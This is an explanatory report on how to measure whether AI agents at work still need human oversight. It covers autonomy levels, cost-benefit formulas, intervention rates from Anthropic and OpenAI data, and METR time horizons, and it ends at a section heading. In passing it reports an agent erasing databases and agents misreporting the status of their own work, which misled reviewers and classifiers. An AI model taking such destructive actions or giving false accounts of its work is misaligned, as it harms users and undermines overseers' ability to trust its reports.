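# Signs that AI agents still need human oversight at work, and how to measure them

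## What it means for an agent to need oversight

AI agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser, a database or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Businesses now give them work that employees used to do from start to finish, such as writing and testing software, answering customers, repairing data and compiling reports. Much of the time, somebody still tells the agent what to do, answers its questions, approves some of its actions or checks what it has produced. This is called human oversight. It takes time and wages, so it matters whether agents still need it. Whether people supervise an agent doesn't show whether it needs supervision. They may continue out of habit, or to comply with a rule, long after supervision has stopped being worth the time and wages, or they may stop while the agent still needs it.

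*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes one such job at the oil company ExxonMobil. Sensors send drilling data to a company platform in real time, and some of the readings go missing. A user asks the agent to find and fix the gaps. A coordinating program passes the request to one sub-agent that detects the gaps, then to another that reads the job logs to work out the cause, and then to a third that starts a backfill, which reloads the missing readings.

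People can be involved in this job at several points. Someone sets the goal. Partway through, the agent may lack a fact that only a person has, such as whether a sensor failed or an engineer switched it off. Someone may have to approve the backfill before it runs, and someone may watch the run, ready to stop it. Afterwards, a person may check the repaired data against the source. ExxonMobil keeps a human supervisor who monitors outcomes, approves consequential actions and can reverse them, because an uncontrolled backfill can corrupt downstream data pipelines.

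Software developers similarly spread their supervision over a job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they configured the agent before instructing it, planned jointly with it, monitored it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards. The sample is small and consists of heavy users, but the finding contradicts the common view that oversight means checking the finished product. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that reviewing outputs cannot be enough, because review misses many of the errors agents make and some of their actions are irreversible. The argument is plainly right for irreversible actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the coding company Replit that erased databases, which no review afterwards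 could have prevented.

### Agents and their levels of autonomy

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Both definitions include independence, which makes them awkward to use when measuring how independent agents are. The plainer definition, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, does not specify how independent the system is.

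Human oversight covers directing, approving, monitoring, reviewing or correcting an agent's work. An intervention is a human act during the task that changes what the agent does, such as a correction or an answer to its question. A supervisor who watches for an hour without changing what the agent does has provided oversight without intervening. Full autonomy means that the agent does a job from assignment to accepted result with no human contribution in between. An agent that runs all night without a pause still falls short of full autonomy if an engineer spends the morning repairing its work before it is accepted.

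In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort the arrangements between constant human control and full autonomy into five levels, based on the user's role. They apply each level to the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
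| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches, summarizes on request and completes code | Control everything; the agent acts only on the user's call or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads the literature while the user forms hypotheses and analyzes data | Take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, without taking over |
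| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a login screen, needs a key for a tool or wants the format confirmed | Remove obstacles; approve or reject consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | Read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same in every row to make their main point, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from what the agent is capable of. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action sits low on the scale, while a program that can only do arithmetic sits high if it runs in the background with nobody watching. Level 5 is not quite full autonomy, because the level describes a design and full autonomy describes how a particular job went. A level 4 agent that meets no obstacle may finish without help,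 and a level 5 agent may deliver a report that its reader has to rewrite.

Zheng and colleagues turn the separation into an approval procedure that grades an agent on two five-point scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. The permission grade alone can understate an agent's capability. The data-gap agent, for example, scores four for capability, but ExxonMobil runs it at three. A second agent supports engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It scores three for capability but runs at two, so it gives advice and takes no action, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down a well.

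Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of the same gap on a larger scale. It reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each new model that one would expect if capability alone set the limit. The paper concludes that people were giving models less latitude than the models could handle. This inference is fairly loose, since the number and kind of users were also changing.

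### Present, required and needed

Oversight is present when a person actually does it, and required when a law, contract, company policy or product's default setting calls for it. An agent needs oversight when the savings from removing the person would not make up for the worse results.

In practice, the oversight an agent gets can differ from the oversight it needs. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whatever a given system's error rate. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, so some of the approvals in Anthropic's data exist because nobody changed the setting. A firm may also drop oversight that it needs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how this could happen. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying the result. In the model, firms deploy unverified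 work and let hidden risks build up. This is a theoretical prediction, but it is enough to show that an agent nobody checks may still need checking.

Oversight can also be little more than a formality. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises firms to assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise needed to intervene meaningfully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that counting the patches that pass through human review does not measure how deep the review was or whether the reviewer ever changed a verdict.

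Testers could measure more directly how much human involvement an agent needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a method called assisted evaluation, in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it misses a chosen success rate, they allow approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels of autonomy until the agent reaches the rate. The result is the least involvement with which the agent succeeds. This is a closer measure of need than a product's design can provide. It is also closer than the method in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which scores an agent's code for impact and oversight without running it, and so captures the oversight that developers built in. Assisted evaluation still leaves open how to choose the success rate and whether the help was worth the effort.

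### When oversight is worth its cost

Let e₀ be the share of jobs that end in an error when the agent works alone, and e₁ the share that end in an error despite oversight. Let L be the loss from one error and c the cost of oversight per job. Without oversight the average job costs e₀ × L in errors. With oversight it costs e₁ × L in errors plus c for the supervision. Oversight is worth keeping when it lowers the total, that is, when

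(e₀ − e₁) × L > c.

Suppose a review costs $20 and cuts an agent's error rate from 10% to 4%. If an error costs $500, the review saves an average of 0.06 × $500 = $30, more than it costs. If an error costs $200, the review saves only $12, less than it costs, even though the agent, reviewer and error rates are the same. The break-even cost of an error is $20 ÷ 0.06, or about $333. At $200, even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 0.10 × $200 = $20, just enough to cover the fee. Whether an agent needs oversight therefore depends on the task and its stakes, and a claim that a model needs oversight is incomplete unless it specifies the work.

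Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same rule in a form that shows how good an agent must be before review stops paying. If q is the probability that the output is correct, review has the lower expected loss exactly when

q < 1 − e₁ − c/L.

With the numbers above, the threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 92% at a loss of $500, and 1 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 86% at a loss of $200. An agent that is right 90% of the time therefore needs review when the loss is $500 but not when it is $200. Lonkar derives the rule for software that reads financial documents and offers no data. The proof doesn't require any, but the inputs are hard to get because reviewers differ in skill and sometimes introduce errors, and work queues up in front of them.

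The same comparison can be made in time instead of dollars. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets the time to look up a single item at 3 minutes and the time lost to an error that escapes at 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average once the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The experiment gave these figures to an AI reviewer in 540 separate sessions. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the reviewer switched between the two near the break-even point.

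The reviewer in this experiment was itself an AI system, so its review doesn't count as human oversight. In the formula, the error rate "without oversight" has to be the rate under the best arrangement that leaves the human out, which may include automatic tests, a second AI system or a better model. A human reviewer who catches only what a free automatic test would also catch therefore adds nothing to the left side of the inequality. In another of the paper's comparisons, on 20 packets of material, neither a cheaper model's drafts followed by review nor a stronger model working alone let any errors through, but the drafts with review cost 2.2 times as much.

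A firm can also leave the job to people instead of using an agent. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, ties that choice to how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Extracting fields from a document is slow to do and quick to check, so an agent saves time even if a person reviews every output. In work that consists mostly of judgment, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so an agent that needs full review saves little time and may not be worth using.

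The cost of review, c, also changes as agents improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, summarizes research finding that the pay required to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers must put effort into checking outputs that are nearly always correct. A better agent therefore reduces the amount a reviewer can save while increasing c.

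The comparison applies to each human contribution separately. ExxonMobil could find that approving backfills is worthwhile but watching the search for gaps is not. "Removing the human" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these tasks would stop. The averages are also a poor guide to very rare, ruinous errors, because nobody has reliable figures for how often they happen or how much damage they do.

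### What makes a fact an indicator

Few employers know all four quantities, so most evidence about whether an agent needs oversight is indirect. A fact indicates need only if it is more likely when agents need oversight than when they do not. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the indicator's strength. Multiplying the prior odds that an agent needs oversight by this ratio gives the updated odds.

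A firm's statement that it keeps a human in the loop is weak evidence that its agents need supervision. A firm whose agents need it will very probably make the statement, but a firm whose agents don't will probably make it too, to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers. If the chances are, say, 95% and 85%, the ratio is about 1.1, and the statement should raise someone's estimate that the agents need supervision from 50% to only 53%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, likewise treats a nominal human in the loop as weak evidence unless the people involved have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

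Usage figures also give a reason for caution about treating human involvement as a sign that an agent needs oversight. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by agents, such as running a piece of code), Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. If harder tasks produce more errors and people were involved where they were most needed, the share would be higher for complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who delegate more. If either explanation is right, human involvement depends heavily on convenience or the user's experience.

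Suppose an employer removes the human from a random selection of jobs and the results on those jobs get worse. That would be quite likely if oversight was improving results and unlikely otherwise. If the chances are 80% and 10%, the finding is eight times as likely when oversight helps, which raises a 50% initial probability that it helps to 89%. The selection has to be random because employers tend to put people on the difficult or dangerous jobs. A plain comparison of supervised and unsupervised work may therefore show more errors under supervision, even where supervisors prevent many. Random removal makes the two groups of jobs alike, on average, in everything except supervision. Someone still has to weigh the difference in results against the cost of the supervisors.

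Experiments of this design exist for older kinds of automation. At the fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked the managers' overrides at random. In their larger experiment, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Overrides that a forecast had rated as promising raised profit. An earlier experiment on 32,000 products was limited to overrides with poor forecasts, and blocking those raised profit. The company would therefore do best to allow some overrides and block others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that managers' overrides at a car parts retailer lowered profit overall, but that managers beat the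 software on products whose sales were still growing. Neither system was an AI agent in today's sense, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's agents need people. They do show that the need can vary from product to product within a single firm using a single tool.

Randomized experiments on AI agents tend not to test directly whether the agent needs oversight. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Some workers supervised an agent that handled standard chats, and could take over when it failed; the others handled every chat themselves. Chats were shorter with the agent, and customers rated the standard chats substantially lower. These results don't show whether the agent needed its supervisors, because the experiment compares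 a supervised agent with no agent. Testing that would require a third group in which the agent worked without supervision.

Even a well-designed test that removes oversight can mislead when it finds no difference. The agent may have been good enough alone, or the supervisors may have been missing its errors all along. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes the second explanation plausible. In a controlled study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible symptom, and the participants were often highly confident while missing them. Removing such reviewers would change little. An employer would have learned only that this form of review was not worth $20, but might conclude that the agent was ready to work alone.

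## How often people have to step in

If a person supervises an agent for a month and never has to correct it, answer its questions or take over from it, the agent can probably manage without that kind of supervision. Interventions are therefore a sign that an agent still needs oversight, and companies can count many of them from logs they already keep. Published rates range from under 5% to more than half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

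### What counts as an intervention

An engineer working with ExxonMobil's agent for repairing drilling data might point out that it has misread a job log (a correction), answer its question about whether someone switched off a sensor, approve the backfill, ask it to include a second well (a changed request), or stop it and reload the readings by hand (a takeover). All of these except the approval change what the agent does, so they are interventions. Refusing the backfill would also change what the agent does, so it makes sense to count refusals as interventions and log approvals separately. If approvals counted too, a product that asks permission for everything would have an intervention rate near 100%, however good its agent was.

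A correction suggests that the agent made a mistake, but an answer may supply a fact that no agent could have known, and a changed request may only mean that the person had a new idea. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, separates these cases. It counts a message as pushback if the person corrects the agent, interrupts it before it has finished, or redirects it because of what it did. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts as a correction. The paper does not count messages that give the next step, answer the agent's question, or add information the agent could not have had.

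The measured rate of intervention depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work the agent does in response. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had stopped. Counting only interruptions would have missed about nine-tenths of these interventions.

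Users pushed back in half of all turns, but an AI model that rated the same sessions for success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. The most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, someone with a stable goal who corrects the agent meticulously. Some of those corrections were presumably needed for the session to succeed and others were matters of taste, but the count alone doesn't distinguish between them.

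### Rates per action, turn, session, task and hour

The intervention rate is the share of tasks, or of some other unit, with at least one intervention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off about ten actions by the agent. The table converts two interruption rates, 5% and 9% of turns, to other units. It assumes that interruptions are independent, and it uses invented figures of three sessions per task and three minutes per turn for illustration.

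| Unit | 5% of turns interrupted | 9% of turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Action (ten per turn) | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Turn | 5% | 9% |
| Session (four turns) | 19% | 31% |
| Task (three sessions) | 46% | 68% |
| Hour of agent work (three minutes per turn) | 1 interruption | 1.8 interruptions |

In practice, interruptions probably cluster in sessions that are going badly, so the actual figures for sessions and tasks would be lower than these. Even so, a vendor could correctly say that the agent in the left-hand column was interrupted in one action out of 200, while a critic could correctly say that nearly half its tasks needed an interruption.

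The intervention rate can also rise in one unit while it falls in another. Suppose an old agent takes ten turns to do a job and needs one correction per job, while its replacement takes two turns and needs one correction every two jobs. Corrections per job have halved, but corrections per turn have risen from 10% to 25%. Rates per hour have a similar problem, since an agent that doubles its speed will double its interventions per hour even if it needs no more help on each job.

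The task is usually the best unit for judging how much human oversight an agent needs, because it is what an employer would hand over. A session is a poor substitute, since a user may finish several tasks in one session or spread a single task over a week. Tasks vary in size, though. If an agent completes fifty tasks that would each take a skilled person ten minutes, but fails at one that would take 40 hours, it has completed 98% of its tasks unaided but only 17% of the work. Weighting each task by the time a skilled person would need corrects for this.

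### How much latitude Claude Code's users give it

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy draws on two sources. One is a sample of individual tool calls from the interface through which thousands of customers run their own agents. It covers many kinds of use but doesn't show how one call connects to the next. The other is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, but only in one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude, the company's AI model, classify it.

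The longest turns grew to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a doubling of the user base and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is at best a rough guide to how much supervision an agent needs, because it can change with the users and their work. A faster model also scores lower on this measure, because it does the same job in a shorter turn.

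Figures from Anthropic's staff are closer to an intervention rate. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic takes both the longer turns and the staff figures as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more freedom than people give them. If the overhang exists, some of today's oversight is unnecessary. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the testing organization METR that its model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, compared with about 42 minutes for the longest turns. It acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the agent spent, so an agent that did five hours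 of human work in 42 minutes would produce the same gap even if its users gave it all the freedom it could handle.

The staff figures are ambiguous too. Claude was succeeding more often by December, so people may have stepped in less because less was going wrong. In that case, they were already giving the agent as much autonomy as it could handle. Anthropic's claim of an overhang may well be correct, but usage data can't establish it. Researchers would have to let agents run further than their users normally allow and find that the results are no worse.

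The same study shows that the rate depends on the user's experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Yet interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they inspect each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Whether oversight appears to decline or grow with experience therefore depends on whether one counts approvals or interruptions.

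Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. These users were probably unusual to begin with. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

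| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test output or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could now carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, on their own | 7% |
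| To have an action approved first | 11% | They now wanted something different | 5% |

Only part of the intervention rate reflects what the agent is unable to do. The last three reasons for interrupting, which make up 19%, need not involve any mistake by the agent. The largest category mixes corrections with context the agent may have had no way of knowing. Of Claude's own stops, 23% were for access or approval, and a more capable model would keep making those stops until somebody changed its permissions.

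In Anthropic's study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask, although most of their sessions also came from Claude Code. The two studies may have counted different things as questions.

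The estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop includes people who approve an action without changing it, so it doesn't measure how often people intervene. Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound because, when its researchers checked Claude's classifications, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. The bound covers only involvement visible around the tool call. A customer's staff may review the finished work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

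### Tasks that agents complete unaided

OpenAI has counted interventions by task, which is closer to what an employer would want to know. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers coding agents in the company's research organization. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

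That figure leaves out the failures. The unaided completion rate includes them, because it is the share of all assigned tasks that the agent completes successfully without an intervention. If S is the success rate and a is the share of successes that involved an intervention, the unaided completion rate is

U = S × (1 − a).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and gets help on 44 of those 80 (55%). It completes the other 36 alone, so its unaided completion rate is 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%. If people also step in on 18 of the 20 failures, the intervention rate is (44 + 18) / 100 = 62%. Nobody steps in on the remaining two failures, perhaps because nobody notices that anything is wrong.

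The unaided completion rate should be reported with the overall success rate, because agents with the same unaided rate can differ in how often people contribute to their successes. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, 44 of them with human help, has an unaided completion rate of 36%. So does an agent that succeeds on only 40 of 100 tasks, four of them with help.

In November, OpenAI published figures on how often agents completed tasks without help, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training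 runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model for its users. OpenAI updated its method for the March-to-October comparison, so it would be unwise to combine these rates with the September finding.

Some press coverage misinterpreted these figures. The hours are how long a task would take a person, so an agent might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes or work on it all day. The TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the tasks "multi-hour research jobs", which readers could easily take to mean that the agents worked for hours. Its summary also reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding tasks, but that 75% includes any tasks the agent finished after somebody helped. In the example with 100 tasks, the same mistake would turn a 20% failure rate into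 64%.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's own research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. People can still step in several times during such a task, so comparing the 26% with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show which company's agents need less help.

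An agent that works unaided may also succeed because of decisions a person made beforehand. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic attributes to people about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The OpenAI figures are still the best published evidence that agents need human help while they work. The company's researchers know these agents well and have good reason to let them work alone, yet in October the agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and about a third of the longer ones. Both rates would probably be much higher if the agents didn't need help with such work. The strength of this evidence depends on which tasks people assign, whether their help was necessary, and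 who judges the outcome.

### Which tasks people delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not reflect a doubling of ability. The gap between the success rates for monitoring (79%) and for inference and serving code (25%) shows how much that could matter. If agents worked only on inference and serving code, their unaided completion rate would be 25%. If 39% of their tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference and serving code, the rate would be 46%, even though the agents were no better at either job. OpenAI's September report did find a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs between January and August, but the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from shifts like this.

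Moving to harder tasks has the opposite effect. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They had an AI model estimate how long requests would take an experienced person, using a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

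These are shares of users, and the share of requests that are large may have grown much less. If one request in 100 is large, someone who sends ten a month has about a 10% chance of sending a large one, and someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance. Heavier use could account for part of the increase. Epoch AI, a research group that has analyzed code contributions to Codex, also warns that AI models' estimates of human time are imperfect and give only an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Requests also don't show whether the agent did what the user wanted.

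Even so, the increase is large enough to make a simple trend in interventions hard to interpret. Suppose an agent's unaided completion rate improves from 60% to 70% on short tasks and from 20% to 40% on long ones. Encouraged by the improvement, its users cut the share of short tasks they assign from 80% to 30%. The overall completion rate then falls from 52% to 49%, even though the agent has become better at both kinds of task. If half the tasks had been short in both periods, the rate would have risen from 40% to 55%.

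OpenAI's grouping by human time removes some of this distortion, but the kind of work can still vary within each group. The mix of work can also change quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

Johnston and colleagues also found that the first request in a Codex thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to ask for the bulk of the job first and refine it afterwards. A rate per turn weights large requests and small refinements equally, which is another reason to count by task.

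### Unnecessary help, missed errors and wrong verdicts

When a person steps in, the agent might have succeeded without help. In the example with 100 tasks, the agent completed 36 alone and 44 with help. If it could have completed half of those 44 alone, its success rate without people would have been 58%. The logs record only that it completed 36 tasks and failed two without intervention, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 98%. If no intervention turned a success into a failure, the upper limit drops to 80%. But interventions can do harm, as in Zalando's pricing experiments, where blocking the managers' less promising overrides raised profit.

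The measured unaided completion rate is thus a minimum for what the agent could do alone, provided that the log contains all the help and the verdicts are correct, but neither can be assumed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment between developers and agents in 20,574 coding sessions, but could identify it only where a developer objected in the conversation. If a developer rewrites the agent's code without mentioning it, the chat log has no record of the help, and a researcher working from that log could score the task as unaided.

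People also overlook errors. If the classifier misses them too, it counts a failed task as an unaided success. Agents can contribute to this, because their false reports may mislead a classifier that relies on the transcript. In 22.6% of the problem episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, for instance whether it had succeeded.

Classifiers also make mistakes. Tang and colleagues had an AI model extract 29,896 problem episodes from the sessions. A second pass, in which a model checked each claim against its evidence, kept only 16,118 (53.9%). The first pass had flagged behavior that the developer never complained about, and had blamed agents for failures based on files that were missing from the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. A company that relied on a single unchecked pass could count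 nearly twice as many problems as it should.

The unaided completion rate also depends on how success is defined. Among Claude Code sessions that produced code and came from people in software-related occupations, Anthropic judged 89% to be at least partly successful. Only 34% met its stricter standard, which requires full success and hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed work. Switching between these standards would change a company's unaided completion rate far more than most new models do. OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September analysis. If many of those tasks failed, its success rates were too high.

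### A better way to measure it

An employer that assigns the work can avoid most of these problems, but it would have to keep the mix of tasks fixed, record why people step in, and forbid intervention on randomly selected tasks.

To hold the mix of tasks constant, the employer lists the kinds of task in its workload and records each kind's share during a base period. It then calculates the unaided completion rate for each kind and averages the rates, weighted by the base-period shares. The list should include tasks that people don't yet delegate, and the employer should assign a sample of these to agents to measure how often they complete them unaided. Otherwise the measure covers only the work that people already trust agents to do.

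Each intervention should be logged with its reason and the minutes it took, including repairs that someone makes outside the chat. Useful categories are an error by the agent, a missing fact, missing access, a refused action, a changed request and the person's own preference. Separating them matters because they have different remedies. A missing password, for example, calls for a change in permissions. In 44% of the cases where an agent misread a developer's intent, Tang and colleagues traced the problem to an underspecified request. A fuller brief might have prevented some of those corrections, even with the same model.

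For the experiment, the employer randomly divides the tasks into two groups before work starts. In the first group, nobody may intervene until the agent hands in its result. In the second, people step in as usual. Agents in both groups get the same brief and the same access, so that none fails because it lacks a password. If an agent in the first group asks a question, an automatic reply tells it to use its best judgment. Reviewers who don't know which group a result came from then judge all the results by the same standard.

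The analysis has to keep every task in its original group, even if someone breaks the rule against intervening and helps the agent. Moving those tasks to the other group would remove the agent's worst cases from the group without intervention and make the agent look better than it is. An emergency stop counts as a failure. Work that could do lasting damage should be done in a copy of the real system or left out of the experiment.

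Suppose agents succeed on 80% of tasks when people are allowed to step in and 60% when they aren't. Intervention then raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, regardless of how often people step in. If it takes an average of 15 minutes per task, at $80 an hour, it costs $20 per task. That is worthwhile when a failed task costs more than $100 ($20 ÷ 0.20). If agents succeeded on 79% of tasks without help, the break-even cost would be $2,000, and most employers could stop intervening in ordinary work.

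The employer needs about 290 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,090 per group. A third group, in which people may answer the agent's questions but not correct it, would show how much of the benefit comes from supplying facts and how much from catching mistakes. All the groups would still get the same review at the end, so it would take a separate test to find out whether that review is needed.

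## Where agents fail on long tasks

It is hard to tell from logs of real work what an agent would do alone, because people choose which tasks to assign and when to help. In a benchmark, testers give every agent the same tasks and score the results without helping. The best-known benchmark for long tasks belongs to METR, the nonprofit that produced the five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time a human takes to do it.

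### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as 4 hours (the square root of 2 × 8), whereas an ordinary average would be 5 hours.

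The agent then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text it may generate. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and people review runs that may have involved cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where t is the human time of a task and p is the probability that the agent succeeds at it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 5 minutes to 10 has the same effect on the odds as going from 5 hours to 10.

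To find the horizon for a success rate q, set p equal to q and solve for t:

t = 2^[(α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β].

Suppose α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the horizon is about 37 minutes.

A horizon is the time a task takes a person, not the time an agent can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an employer can automate, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The people METR timed were new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours, and an employee who knows the code would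 probably finish it sooner.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, writes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer.

### The November 2026 update

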